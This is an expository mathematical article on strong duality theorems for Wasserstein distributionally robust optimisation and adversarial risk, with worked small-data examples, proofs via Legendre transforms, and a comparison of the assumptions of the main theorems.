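# Strong duality in Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial risk: theorems, assumptions and limits

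## Worst-case expected loss, transport costs and the two kinds of duality

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions from data that may misrepresent the conditions in which the decision will apply. The analyst starts from a nominal distribution, usually one that puts equal weight on each recorded observation, and considers every distribution reachable from it by moving probability mass at limited transport cost. A decision is judged by its expected loss under the worst of those distributions. Adversarial risk, a related quantity from machine learning, is the expected loss of a classifier when an attacker may shift every input by a bounded distance. Both worst-case expected loss and adversarial risk involve a search over infinitely many possibilities, which duality theorems replace with a smaller problem that can often be solved.

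### Origins

The transport side of the subject goes back to Monge's problem of moving earth at the least cost. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, recount that Kantorovich took it up in 1942, when linear programming was new. The worst-case side comes from operations research, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in a set. Researchers neglected the idea until the late 1990s.

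In 2007, Pflug and Wozabal were the first to study a set of distributions within a transport budget of a reference distribution, for portfolio problems with finitely many outcomes. In 2018, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, showed that such problems on continuous spaces can be reformulated exactly as finite convex programmes. Later proofs extended the underlying duality to Polish spaces, which are separable spaces whose topology comes from a complete metric; Euclidean space is the standard case.

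Machine learning researchers arrived at the same mathematics by studying adversarial attacks. Small changes to an input can make a trained neural network give a wrong answer. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list real-world examples, including stickers on stop signs and voice commands that people cannot hear. Goodfellow and colleagues responded to this weakness with adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst nearby version of each training input. Theorists then found that they could describe the attacker as transporting probability mass. Kim and Kwon's central limit theorems for the adversarial training risk, from September 2026, rely on that description.

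### Moving a small data set

In a simple example, the nominal distribution P̂ puts weight 1/4 on each of four observations on the real line, at 0, 1, 2 and 4. A fixed model errs exactly on inputs x ≥ 3. A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible data point, and here the loss f equals 1 for x ≥ 3 and 0 elsewhere. Only the observation at 4 has a loss of 1, so the expected loss under P̂ is 1/4.

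To measure how far another distribution P lies from P̂, picture the two as piles of sand, an image that Kuhn and colleagues use. A coupling of P̂ and P is a joint distribution of pairs (x̂, x) in which the first coordinate has distribution P̂ and the second has distribution P. One can read it as a plan for how much of the sand at each x̂ goes to each x. A cost function c(x̂, x) ≥ 0, with c(x, x) = 0, sets the price of carrying one unit of mass from x̂ to x. The transport cost is the expected price under the cheapest plan:

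T(P̂, P) = inf { E_γ[c(X̂, X)] : γ is a coupling of P̂ and P }.

The definition takes an infimum because plans that produce the same distribution can have different average transport costs. With c(x̂, x) = |x̂ − x|, swapping the mass at 0 with the mass at 4 leaves the data set unchanged at an average cost of 2, while leaving everything in place has a cost of 0. When both distributions sit on finitely many points, finding the minimum-cost plan is the classical transportation problem of linear programming.

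If d is the distance on the space and c = d^p for some p ≥ 1, the p-th root of the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance of order p. The Wasserstein ball of order p contains every P with T(P̂, P) ≤ ρ, so an average budget ρ corresponds to a radius of ρ^(1/p) in that distance. The worst-case expected loss is

L(ρ) = sup { E_P[f(X)] : T(P̂, P) ≤ ρ }.

The attacker is whoever chooses P in this formula, although in many applications the term just stands for bad luck or a shift in conditions.

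With p = 1 and ρ = 1/2 in the example, the attacker gains most per unit of transport cost by moving the observation at 2 to 3. This moves a mass of 1/4 by one unit and uses half the budget. The observation at 1 is two units from 3, so the remaining 1/4 is enough to move half its mass. The resulting distribution has mass 1/4 at 0, 1/8 at 1, 3/8 at 3 and 1/4 at 4, and its expected loss is 5/8. Splitting one observation in this way is typical. Gao and Kleywegt proved that for equally weighted observations, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits the mass of at most one observation.

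### Average budgets and per-point budgets

Adversarial risk gives each observation its own allowance ε:

R(ε) = E_P̂[ sup { f(x) : d(X̂, x) ≤ ε } ].

With ε = 1/2, none of the observations at 0, 1 and 2 can reach 3, and the adversarial risk stays at 1/4. The same number, spent as an average, brought the loss to 5/8. The gap persists over a range of budgets:

| Budget | Worst-case expected loss, average budget (p = 1) | Adversarial risk, per-point budget |
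|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

An average budget lets the attacker leave most of the data alone and use the whole budget on a few observations, or on a small part of one. A part with mass m can move a distance ρ/m, which grows without limit as m shrinks. For the loss f(x) = x², moving mass m from the observation at 0 contributes m(ρ/m)² = ρ²/m, so the worst-case expected loss of order 1 is infinite for every positive ρ. A per-point budget prevents this because unused allowance at one observation cannot be used at another, and the adversarial risk for the same loss is the average of (|x̂| + ε)², which is finite.

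W∞ is the distance between distributions that matches a per-point budget. It is the smallest achievable bound on how far any mass moves. Informally, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains, P lies within W∞ distance ε of P̂ if one can produce P by perturbing each point of P̂ by at most ε. The attacked distribution above has a transport cost of 1/2, but its W∞ distance from the data is 2 because half of the observation at 1 moved two units. The Wasserstein distance of order p tends to W∞ as p grows, but Kuhn and colleagues treat the limit as a different kind of problem because the expected cost is linear in the transport plan for finite p, while the quantity to minimise for W∞ is not convex. Under measurability conditions, adversarial risk equals the worst-case expected loss over the infinity-Wasserstein ball, the set of all P within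 W∞ distance ε of P̂.

In classification, a data point is an input paired with a label. The usual models forbid the attacker to change labels by making the cost infinite between points with different labels. An infinite cost can also enforce a per-point budget. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses a cost that is 0 up to distance ε and infinite beyond it, which reduces its general transport problem to adversarial training.

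### Suprema that no distribution attains

Both formulas contain a supremum, the least upper bound of a set of values, which need not be a maximum. If the model instead errs only for x > 3, mass from 2 must travel slightly more than one unit to cause an error. With ρ = 1/2, every permitted distribution then has an expected loss strictly below 5/8, though some come arbitrarily close. The worst-case expected loss is still 5/8, but no distribution attains it. With a per-point budget, the same change to the model can change the value. At ε = 1, the observation at 2 can no longer move past 3, so the adversarial risk drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

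The general cause of this difference is that L is concave in ρ, while adversarial risk can jump as ε grows. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) proved the concavity in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Concavity makes L continuous for ρ > 0 where it is finite, so a budget constraint with "at most" gives the same value as one with "less than". At a jump in adversarial risk, such as those here at 1, 2 and 3, the two constraints give different values.

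Only one of the two losses is upper semicontinuous. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is at least the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. The loss with errors at x ≥ 3 has this property because its value at 3 is 1. The loss with errors at x > 3 does not, because it is 0 at 3 but 1 at 3.1, 3.01 and so on. Pydi and Jog (2022) showed in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, for upper semicontinuous losses on Euclidean space, the infinity-Wasserstein ball always contains a worst-case distribution.

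Under an average budget, a continuous loss does not guarantee that a worst case exists. Suppose there is a single observation at 0, with p = 1, ρ = 1 and f(x) = max(0, x − 1). Moving mass m to the point 1/m uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of 1 − m. The supremum is 1, but the attacker can only approach it, by moving less and less mass farther and farther away. Gao and Kleywegt accordingly tie the existence of a worst case to the growth rate of the loss.

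### Is the worst case a minimum over one number?

The attacker's problem is an optimisation over all distributions in a ball, but its dual has a single variable, the multiplier λ ≥ 0. The dual replaces the transport budget ρ with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. Each observation x̂ can then be treated separately, by maximising f(x) − λc(x̂, x) over x. The average of these optimal values, plus λρ, the penalty for using the whole budget, is at least L(ρ) for every λ ≥ 0. This is weak duality, and it needs almost no assumptions. In the example with ρ = 1/2, the upper bound is 1 at λ = 0 and 3/4 at λ = 1. At λ = 1/2 it is 5/8, which equals the worst-case expected loss.

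Strong duality for a fixed loss means that the best of these bounds is exact, so that L(ρ) equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E_P̂[sup_x {f(x) − λc(X̂, x)}]. A one-point example from Zhang and colleagues shows how equality can fail. Let P̂ put all its mass at 0, and let f be 0 at the point 0 and 1 everywhere else. When ρ = 0, no mass can move, so the worst-case expected loss is 0. The dual bound is 1 for every λ, because points arbitrarily close to 0 have loss 1 and arbitrarily small transport cost. For every ρ > 0, both sides equal 1.

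The formula does not depend on where f came from. For example, f may be the loss of a classifier with two labels or with a thousand.

### Can the learner and the attacker change places?

Training adds a learner, who chooses a model θ with loss f_θ to make its worst-case expected loss small. The learner's best guarantee is inf_θ sup_P E_P[f_θ(X)], where the attacker chooses the distribution P after seeing the model. In the opposite order, sup_P inf_θ E_P[f_θ(X)], the attacker chooses P first and the learner then fits the best model to it. The second value is never larger than the first, since a learner who has seen P can do at least as well on P as any model chosen beforehand. A minimax theorem is a result that the two values are equal.

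Duality terms can be confusing because they don't always refer to a minimum over λ. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses "dual" for the attacker's problem over infinity-Wasserstein balls, and Pydi and Jog describe equality between the two orders of play as a zero duality gap.

The four observations show that the order of play can matter even when strong duality holds for every model. Suppose the learner can choose between the original model, which errs for x ≥ 3, and a second model, which errs for x ≤ 0, with the average budget still ρ = 1/2. The second model also has a worst-case expected loss of 5/8, by the same arithmetic in the other direction, and the dual bound is exact for both models at λ = 1/2. A learner who moves first can therefore guarantee an expected loss of 5/8 at best. No input is both at least 3 and at most 0, so the two models' error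 probabilities sum to at most 1. If the attacker moves first, the learner can therefore always pick a model with an expected loss of at most 1/2. The attacker can force a loss of exactly 1/2 by moving the observation at 2 to 3 and the observation at 1 to 0, which uses the whole budget.

Strong duality rewrites the inner supremum separately for each model. Substituting the formula into the learner's problem gives a joint minimum over θ and λ, which is useful for computation, but the learner still moves first. Exchanging the players requires some structure that links the models, usually convexity. If the learner chooses between the two models by tossing a fair coin, and the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome, then the expected loss against any distribution is half the sum of the two error probabilities. This is at most 1/2, so the gap closes. It therefore matters whether a classifier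 is deterministic, with one label per input, or randomised, with a probability for each label. Kim and Kwon describe the step from a parametric family to all measurable randomised classifiers as a convexification of the learner's choices.

Work outside classification separates the questions in the same way. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) first reduces the worst case to a deterministic problem with a norm penalty, for losses that are linear in the uncertain quantity. It then turns to the minimax theorem, for which it adds a further condition that in effect requires the same worst case for every decision.

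The choice of model family affects only the second question. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that restricting the learner to a smaller family, such as neural networks of a given design, cannot lower the learner's best guaranteed loss. The best guaranteed loss over all measurable randomised classifiers is therefore a lower bound for every such family.

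## The dual formula for a fixed loss and its proof

For a loss f, a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and a starting point x̂, write

φ_λ(x̂) = sup_x { f(x) − λc(x̂, x) }.

In this notation the dual formula is, for every budget ρ > 0,

L(ρ) = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λρ + E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] }.

Zhang and colleagues proved the formula for any measurable cost function and any measurable loss with E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞, provided the interchangeability principle holds. They use this principle in the last step of their proof. For a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius r, the formula applies with c = d^p and ρ = r^p.

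The multiplier λ penalises transport, and φ_λ(x̂) is the highest loss, net of this penalty, that an attacker can achieve with a unit of mass at x̂. This value is never below f(x̂), because leaving the mass in place incurs no penalty. When λ is large, the attacker leaves most of the data in place, and as λ falls, longer moves become worthwhile.

The minimising multiplier λ* for budget ρ also gives a valid bound for any other budget ρ′, so L(ρ′) ≤ λ*ρ′ + E_P̂[φ_λ*(X̂)] = L(ρ) + λ*(ρ′ − ρ). Raising the budget by one unit therefore raises the worst-case expected loss by at most λ*. In the earlier example with four observations and ρ = 1/2, λ* = 1/2 because the attacker is partway through moving the observation at 1, which is two units away from an error.

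### Weak duality

The upper bound takes only a few lines to prove. By the definition of φ_λ, every pair of points satisfies

f(x) ≤ φ_λ(x̂) + λc(x̂, x).

Let P be any distribution within the budget and γ a coupling of P̂ and P. Taking expectations under γ gives E_P[f(X)] ≤ E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] + λE_γ[c(X̂, X)]. The infimum of E_γ[c(X̂, X)] over all such couplings is T(P̂, P), which is at most ρ. Hence E_P[f(X)] ≤ E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] + λρ for every P within the budget and every λ ≥ 0.

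Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, start from a dual that minimises over both λ and a function φ. They allow any φ with φ(x̂) + λc(x̂, x) ≥ f(x) for all x̂ and x, and by the same argument λρ + E_P̂[φ(X̂)] is an upper bound. For a given λ, the smallest such function is φ_λ, which gives the lowest bound, so only λ remains to be chosen.

### A two-point example

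Let P̂ put mass 1/2 at 0 and mass 1/2 at 2. The loss f is 1 for x ≥ 3 and 0 elsewhere, the cost is c(x̂, x) = |x̂ − x|, and ρ = 1.

From 0, the attacker's best option is either to stay, which nets 0, or to move to 3, which nets 1 − 3λ. Any other destination has a higher transport cost without adding to the loss. So φ_λ(0) = max(0, 1 − 3λ). Similarly, φ_λ(2) = max(0, 1 − λ). The dual bound is λ plus the average of these two values.

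| Price λ | φ_λ(0) | φ_λ(2) | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bound equals 1 − λ for λ ≤ 1/3, 1/2 + λ/2 for 1/3 ≤ λ ≤ 1, and λ for λ ≥ 1. Its minimum is therefore 2/3, at λ = 1/3.

The following attack shows that this bound is exact. Moving all the mass from 2 to 3 has transport cost 1/2, which is half the budget. The other half is enough to move a mass of 1/6, one third of the mass at 0, from 0 to 3. The attacked distribution then has mass 1/3 at 0 and 2/3 at 3, so its expected loss is 2/3, and by weak duality no attack within the budget can achieve a higher one.

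By the same reasoning, L(ρ) equals ρ up to ρ = 1/2, then 1/2 + (ρ − 1/2)/3 up to ρ = 2, and 1 for larger ρ. The slopes on these three intervals, 1, 1/3 and 0, are the values of the dual variable that minimise the dual objective there.

### Proof by two Legendre transforms

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result by studying L as a function of the budget. They use the Legendre transform, which describes a concave function by the straight lines that lie above its graph. For each slope, the transform gives the point where the lowest such line meets the vertical axis.

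The proof starts by showing that L is concave. Take two budgets ρ₀ and ρ₁, a permitted distribution P₀ for the first and P₁ for the second, and a weight t between 0 and 1. The mixture (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁ has the correspondingly averaged expected loss. Mixing nearly cheapest couplings in the same proportions gives a coupling of P̂ with the mixture, so its transport cost is at most (1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁. An attacker with the averaged budget can therefore do at least as well as the average:

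L((1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁) ≥ (1 − t)L(ρ₀) + tL(ρ₁).

In other words, the attacker may choose between two attacks at random, with any probabilities, because the budget limits only the average cost. L also never decreases, and it is at least E_P̂[f(X̂)]. Therefore L is either finite for every ρ or infinite for every ρ > 0, because if L is infinite at one budget, concavity makes it infinite at all smaller positive budgets.

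The first transform turns the budget into a penalty. For λ ≥ 0, define

M(λ) = sup_{ρ ≥ 0} { L(ρ) − λρ }.

The line M(λ) + λρ is then the lowest line of slope λ that stays on or above the graph of L. In the two-point example, the line of slope 1/3 touches the graph all the way from ρ = 1/2 to ρ = 2, and M(1/3) = 1/3. Now insert the definition of L. The attacker chooses both ρ and P, subject to T(P̂, P) ≤ ρ, to maximise E_P[f(X)] − λρ. For a given P, the best ρ is the smallest one allowed, which is T(P̂, P) itself. Hence

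M(λ) = sup_P { E_P[f(X)] − λT(P̂, P) },

where P ranges over all distributions at finite transport cost from P̂.

The transport cost is an infimum over couplings, and the minus sign in front turns it into a supremum. The two suprema merge into one:

M(λ) = sup_γ E_γ[f(X) − λc(X̂, X)].

Here γ ranges over all joint distributions whose first marginal is P̂. The second marginal is free, so the attacker can choose γ directly instead of first fixing a target distribution and then looking for a coupling with low transport cost.

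The second transform recovers L. At any interior point of the interval on which it is finite, a concave function equals the lowest value among the lines above it. For L this means that, for every ρ > 0,

L(ρ) = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λρ + M(λ) }.

Negative slopes can be ignored because L never decreases. The minimum exists because M is lower semicontinuous (meaning −M is upper semicontinuous) and the expression in braces grows without limit as λ does, since M(λ) ≥ E_P̂[f(X̂)]. If L is infinite for positive budgets, then M is infinite for every λ, so both sides of the formula are infinite. The theorem excludes ρ = 0 because it is an endpoint of the interval, where the lines can all stay above the function.

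The remaining step, M(λ) = E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)], uses the interchangeability principle. No plan can net more than φ_λ(x̂) from a starting point x̂, so M(λ) is at most E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)]. For the reverse inequality, the attacker needs one plan that is nearly optimal from almost every starting point. With finitely many observations and finite suprema, the attacker can construct such a plan by choosing, for any δ > 0 and each observation, a destination whose value is within δ of the supremum. This plan comes within δ of E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)].

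With infinitely many starting points, the function φ_λ might not be measurable, in which case its expectation is undefined, or the separate choices of destination might not combine into a joint distribution. Under the interchangeability principle, φ_λ is measurable with respect to P̂, and the supremum over plans equals the expectation of the pointwise supremum. To derive the principle from more familiar measurability conditions, Zhang and colleagues sort the starting points into bands on which φ_λ varies by at most δ. For each band, they take a plan whose destinations all give a loss, minus λ times the transport cost, above the band's lower edge. They then join these plans together.

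The dual formula holds for all ρ > 0 if and only if f(x) − λc(x̂, x) satisfies the principle for every λ > 0. This condition always holds on a Polish space with Borel measurable f and c.

### Complementary slackness

The dual also identifies which mass a worst-case attack moves. For any plan γ within the budget,

E_γ[f(X)] = E_γ[f(X) − λc(X̂, X)] + λE_γ[c(X̂, X)] ≤ E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] + λρ.

If γ* is a worst-case plan and λ* a minimising price, the two ends are equal, so the inequality has no slack in either term. Blanchet and Murthy write this as two conditions, known as complementary slackness:

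- f(x) − λ*c(x̂, x) = φ_λ*(x̂) for γ*-almost every pair (x̂, x);
- λ*(E_γ*[c(X̂, X)] − ρ) = 0.

Conversely, if a plan within the budget and a multiplier λ* satisfy both conditions, then the plan is a worst case and λ* minimises the dual. Under the first condition, the plan sends mass only to places where the net gain at λ* is greatest. Under the second, it uses the whole budget unless λ* = 0. If λ* = 0, the budget is large enough to put all mass where f is highest.

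In the two-point example with λ* = 1/3, moving from 2 to 3 nets 2/3 and staying at 2 nets 0, so all the mass at 2 must move. Moving from 0 to 3 and staying at 0 both net 0, so the first condition allows any fraction q of the mass at 0 to move. The second condition requires the total transport cost, 1/2 + 3q/2, to equal 1, so q = 1/3.

Blanchet and Murthy generalise this to any loss that is 1 on a closed set A and 0 elsewhere. Let c(x̂, A) be the lowest cost of moving from x̂ to A. If λ* > 0 and every x̂ has a point in A that attains this cost, then mass with c(x̂, A) < 1/λ* moves into A and mass with c(x̂, A) > 1/λ* stays. At the threshold, a fraction (ρ − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁) moves, where c₁ is the cost of moving all mass strictly below the threshold and c₂ is the cost of also moving all mass at the threshold. In the example, c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 2, so the fraction is again 1/3. Gao and Kleywegt describe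 the same attack as a greedy procedure that takes the observations in order of distance until the budget runs out.

When P̂ has no mass exactly at the threshold, no mass needs to be split, and the worst-case probability of A is the nominal probability of a larger set, P̂(c(X̂, A) ≤ 1/λ*). For example, let P̂ be uniform on [0, 3] and ρ = 1/6, with errors still occurring at x ≥ 3. The dual bound is λ/6 + 1/(6λ) for λ ≥ 1/3, and its minimum is at λ = 1. The attacker moves all the mass in [2, 3] to 3, so the worst-case error probability is 1/3.

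Blanchet and Murthy apply this rule to an insurer's probability of ruin. Their nominal distribution is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates the insurer's reserves, and each data point is an entire path. The worst-case ruin probability equals the ordinary Brownian ruin probability for an insurer with less starting capital. In a numerical test with heavy-tailed claims, the worst case for a capital of 200 was equivalent to starting with about 69. The unadjusted Brownian estimate at 200 was far too low, about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times a large-deviation approximation of the true ruin probability, while the worst-case value was conservative, at about 11 times that approximation. Keeping the probability of ruin below 0.01 required a capital of 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the worst-case calculation.

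The slackness conditions also explain why the earlier example with a single observation at 0, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and p = ρ = 1 has no worst case. The dual bound is infinite for λ < 1 and equals λ for λ ≥ 1, so λ* = 1. At λ = 1, the only optimal destination is 0. No plan can satisfy both conditions, because the first keeps all the mass at 0 and the second requires a transport cost of 1.

Gao and Kleywegt give an exact criterion for the existence of a worst case when the loss is upper semicontinuous on Euclidean space. Their growth rate κ is the limit superior of (f(x) − f(x₀)) / d(x, x₀)^p as x moves far away from a fixed point x₀. If some minimising dual multiplier exceeds κ, a worst case exists. If the only minimising multiplier equals κ and is positive, a worst case exists exactly when best destinations exist and the budget lies between the transport cost of sending all mass to the nearest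 of them and that of sending it to the farthest. In the one-point example with f(x) = max(0, x), every x ≥ 0 is a best destination when the multiplier is 1, so the budget is in range, and moving the observation to 1 gives a worst case.

If 0 is the only multiplier that minimises the dual, a worst-case distribution exists only if the loss has a maximiser that can be reached within the budget. Blanchet and Murthy give an example with f(x) = max(0, 1 − e^(−x)), a cost function that always stays below 1, and a budget of 2. The budget never binds, so the worst-case expected loss is 1, but no distribution attains it because f(x) < 1 everywhere.

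### At most N + 1 points

Whenever a worst case exists, there is one that splits at most one of the N equally weighted observations and so occupies at most N + 1 points. To prove this, Gao and Kleywegt start from a worst case that sends each observation to at most two best destinations, one nearer and one farther, and so occupies at most 2N points. They then fix these destinations and let p_i be the fraction of observation i sent to the nearer one.

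Both the expected loss and the transport cost are linear in p₁, …, p_N, so choosing the fractions is a linear programme with N variables, the bounds 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 and a single budget constraint. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where N independent constraints hold with equality. At most one of these is the budget constraint, so at least N − 1 of the fractions are 0 or 1. This solution therefore splits at most one observation in two and moves each of the others whole or not at all, which gives a worst-case distribution on at most N + 1 points. In the two-point example the limit is three points, but the worst case occupies only two because both moving parts end up at 3.

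If f is concave and the data space and cost are convex, even this split is unnecessary, because moving both parts to their weighted average position does not lower the expected loss or raise the cost.

Because only one observation needs to be split, ordinary robust optimisation, which has no probabilities to choose, can also approximate the problem. Gao and Kleywegt replace each observation by K copies of weight 1/(NK), each of which must move as a whole. For a loss with values 0 and 1, rounding the split fraction lowers the expected loss by at most 1/(NK). In the two-point example, the approximation is 1/2 for K = 2, the exact value 2/3 for K = 3, and 5/8 for K = 4.

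### Other proofs of the formula

Earlier proofs take longer, but most of them produce something that the Legendre argument does not. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the work that appeared in print in 2018, treat the case p = 1 with N observations. They split the coupling into N conditional distributions Q₁, …, Q_N, where Q_i describes where the mass of observation i goes. The attacker's problem is then to

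maximise (1/N) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[f(X)] subject to (1/N) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[‖X − x̂_i‖] ≤ ρ.

This is a generalised moment problem, in which the unknowns are distributions and both the objective and the constraint are expectations. A known theorem from conic duality (an extension of linear programming duality to infinite-dimensional cones) justifies exchanging the supremum over the Q_i with the infimum over λ. After the exchange, each Q_i can concentrate on the best destinations for its own observation, and the dual formula follows. The method requires finitely many observations, and the theorem assumes that f is a maximum of finitely many concave functions on a closed convex set. However, it covers ρ = 0 and leads directly to a finite convex programme.

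Blanchet and Murthy allow any nominal distribution on a Polish space, and their proof starts with compact sets and extends from there. On a compact space with a continuous cost, they consider two sets of continuous functions of the pair (x̂, x). One contains the functions of the form φ(x̂) + λc(x̂, x), and the other contains all functions that are at least f(x). A function in both sets gives a dual bound. Fenchel's duality theorem equates the lowest such bound with the value of a maximisation over measures, which is the attacker's problem. To extend the result to lower semicontinuous costs, they approximate the cost from below by continuous costs and take a limit of the optimal plans.

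The proof is harder on non-compact spaces because the second marginal is free, so its mass can escape to infinity. In the classical transport problem both marginals are fixed, which prevents this. Blanchet and Murthy therefore take a plan with finite cost and a compact set that carries all but a fraction 1/n of its mass. They solve the problem on that set, leave the rest of the plan unchanged and let n grow. They then use a minimax theorem to exchange the supremum over plans with the infimum over λ. This step requires a compact range for λ, which exists because no λ above (L(ρ) − E_P̂[f(X̂)])/ρ can be a minimiser when L(ρ) is finite. The proof requires f to be upper semicontinuous, and it also shows that a worst case exists whenever the data space is compact.

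Gao and Kleywegt explicitly construct nearly worst-case distributions. The dual objective λρ + E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] is convex in λ, and its slope is ρ minus the expected transport cost of the best moves, those that maximise loss minus λ times transport cost. The slope changes sign at a minimiser λ*, so the best moves have expected cost at most about ρ for λ just above λ* and at least about ρ for λ just below it. A suitable mixture of these two transport plans has expected cost ρ, and its expected loss approaches the dual value as both values of λ approach λ*.

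In the two-point example, the best plan for λ slightly above 1/3 moves only the mass at 2 and has transport cost 1/2. The best plan for λ slightly below 1/3 moves all the mass and has transport cost 2. Giving weight 2/3 to the first plan and 1/3 to the second brings the transport cost to exactly 1 and gives the attack found earlier. When λ* equals the growth rate κ and no minimiser lies above it, values of λ below λ* can't be used because the dual objective may be infinite there. Gao and Kleywegt then mix in a plan that moves mass very far, with a small enough weight to stay within the budget. Their mixtures approach the supremum for f(x) = max(0, x − 1).

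Blanchet and Murthy objected that the 2016 version of this construction seemed to assume that closed balls are compact, which fails in infinite-dimensional spaces such as the path spaces in their insurance example. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that Gao and Kleywegt's published theorem covers Polish spaces. They describe their own proof as shorter but non-constructive. It uses convex duality only for functions of one real variable, so it needs neither a convex data space nor a continuous loss.

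## What the theorems require of the loss, the cost and the data space

At least six theorems establish the dual formula, each under its own assumptions. Equality fails without some of these assumptions. Others only guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists or serve one method of proof, and later authors could drop them.

The table below builds on a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It includes a theorem by Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann. The proof of that theorem uses a Slater condition, which requires that some point satisfy the constraints strictly.

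| Theorem | Loss f | Cost c | Nominal distribution P̂ | Data space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | maximum of finitely many concave functions | norm | empirical | convex subset of Euclidean space |
| Zhao and Guan | bounded | continuous | empirical | convex and compact |
| Blanchet and Murthy | upper semicontinuous, integrable under P̂ | lower semicontinuous | any Borel distribution | Polish |
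| Gao and Kleywegt | measurable, integrable under P̂ | d^p for a metric d | any Borel distribution | Polish |
| Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann | maximum of finitely many concave functions | convex | empirical | convex subset of Euclidean space |
| Zhang and colleagues | measurable, E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞ | measurable, values in [0, ∞], c(x, x) = 0 | any | any on which the interchangeability principle holds |

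Preprints of two of these papers assume more than the table shows. In a 2017 version, Blanchet and Murthy require c to be finite and to vanish only when the two points coincide. An early version of Gao and Kleywegt's 2023 paper requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous. The journal version of *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which has the most general theorem, still allows any transport cost, measurable loss and nominal distribution, provided the interchangeability principle holds.

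For positive budgets, the last row of the table covers all the others. Equality does not require a convex data space, for example. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn need convexity for their conic duality argument and for the finite convex programme that follows from it. Gao and Kleywegt apply their theorem to the control of point processes, where each data point is a finite set of event times in [0, 1]. That data space is neither convex nor finite-dimensional.

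### The budget must be positive

Strong duality can fail at ρ = 0. In the one-point example from the introduction, P̂ is a point mass at 0, c(x̂, x) = |x̂ − x| and f is the indicator of x ≠ 0. The dual at ρ = 0 gives the limit of L(ρ) as ρ falls to 0, which is 1 in this example, but L(0) = 0.

The same failure can occur with a continuous loss if it grows too fast. With f(x) = x² and the same P̂ and c, L(0) is again 0, but x² − λ|x| is unbounded for every λ, so the dual is infinite. Gao and Kleywegt prove that equality extends to ρ = 0 when the loss is upper semicontinuous and its growth rate κ is finite. Each of the two examples violates one of these conditions.

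Zhang and colleagues give a condition that works for general costs. Suppose there is a continuous concave function ω ≥ 0 with ω(0) = 0 such that

f(x) − f(x̂) ≤ ω(c(x̂, x))

for all x and almost every x̂ whenever the cost is finite. A transport plan with expected cost t then raises the expected loss by at most E[ω(c(X̂, X))], and by Jensen's inequality this is at most ω(t). Hence L(ρ) ≤ L(0) + ω(ρ), and L cannot jump at zero. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance and c is the distance, then ω(t) = Kt, so the attacker gains at most Kρ.

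Even when equality holds at ρ = 0, no finite λ may attain the dual minimum. This happens for f(x) = √|x| with the same P̂ and c, which satisfies the condition with ω(t) = √t. For λ > 0, the largest value of √|x| − λ|x| is 1/(4λ), so the dual objective is λρ + 1/(4λ). For ρ > 0 its minimum is √ρ, at λ = 1/(2√ρ), which grows without limit as ρ shrinks to 0. At ρ = 0 the objective is 1/(4λ), which approaches the correct value 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

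### How fast the loss may grow

The growth rate κ is the limit superior of (f(x) − f(x₀)) / d(x, x₀)^p as d(x, x₀) → ∞, and it does not depend on the choice of x₀. Gao and Kleywegt set κ = 0 on a bounded space. If κ = ∞, both sides of the dual formula are infinite for every ρ > 0, so equality holds but gives no useful bound.

If the loss f grows faster than the p-th power of distance, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Suppose P̂ has mass at x₀, and choose points y₁, y₂, … whose losses grow faster than d(y_k, x₀)^p. For large k, the attacker can move a mass of ρ/d(y_k, x₀)^p from x₀ to y_k. This uses exactly the budget ρ and adds a term ρf(y_k)/d(y_k, x₀)^p to the expected loss that grows without limit as k increases. In the dual, f(x) − λd(x̂, x)^p is unbounded above in x for every λ and x̂, so φ_λ is infinite everywhere.

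In *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) extend the attack to nominal distributions with no mass at any single point. They use half the radius to replace P̂ with a distribution on finitely many points, and the other half to move a little mass from one of those points to y_k.

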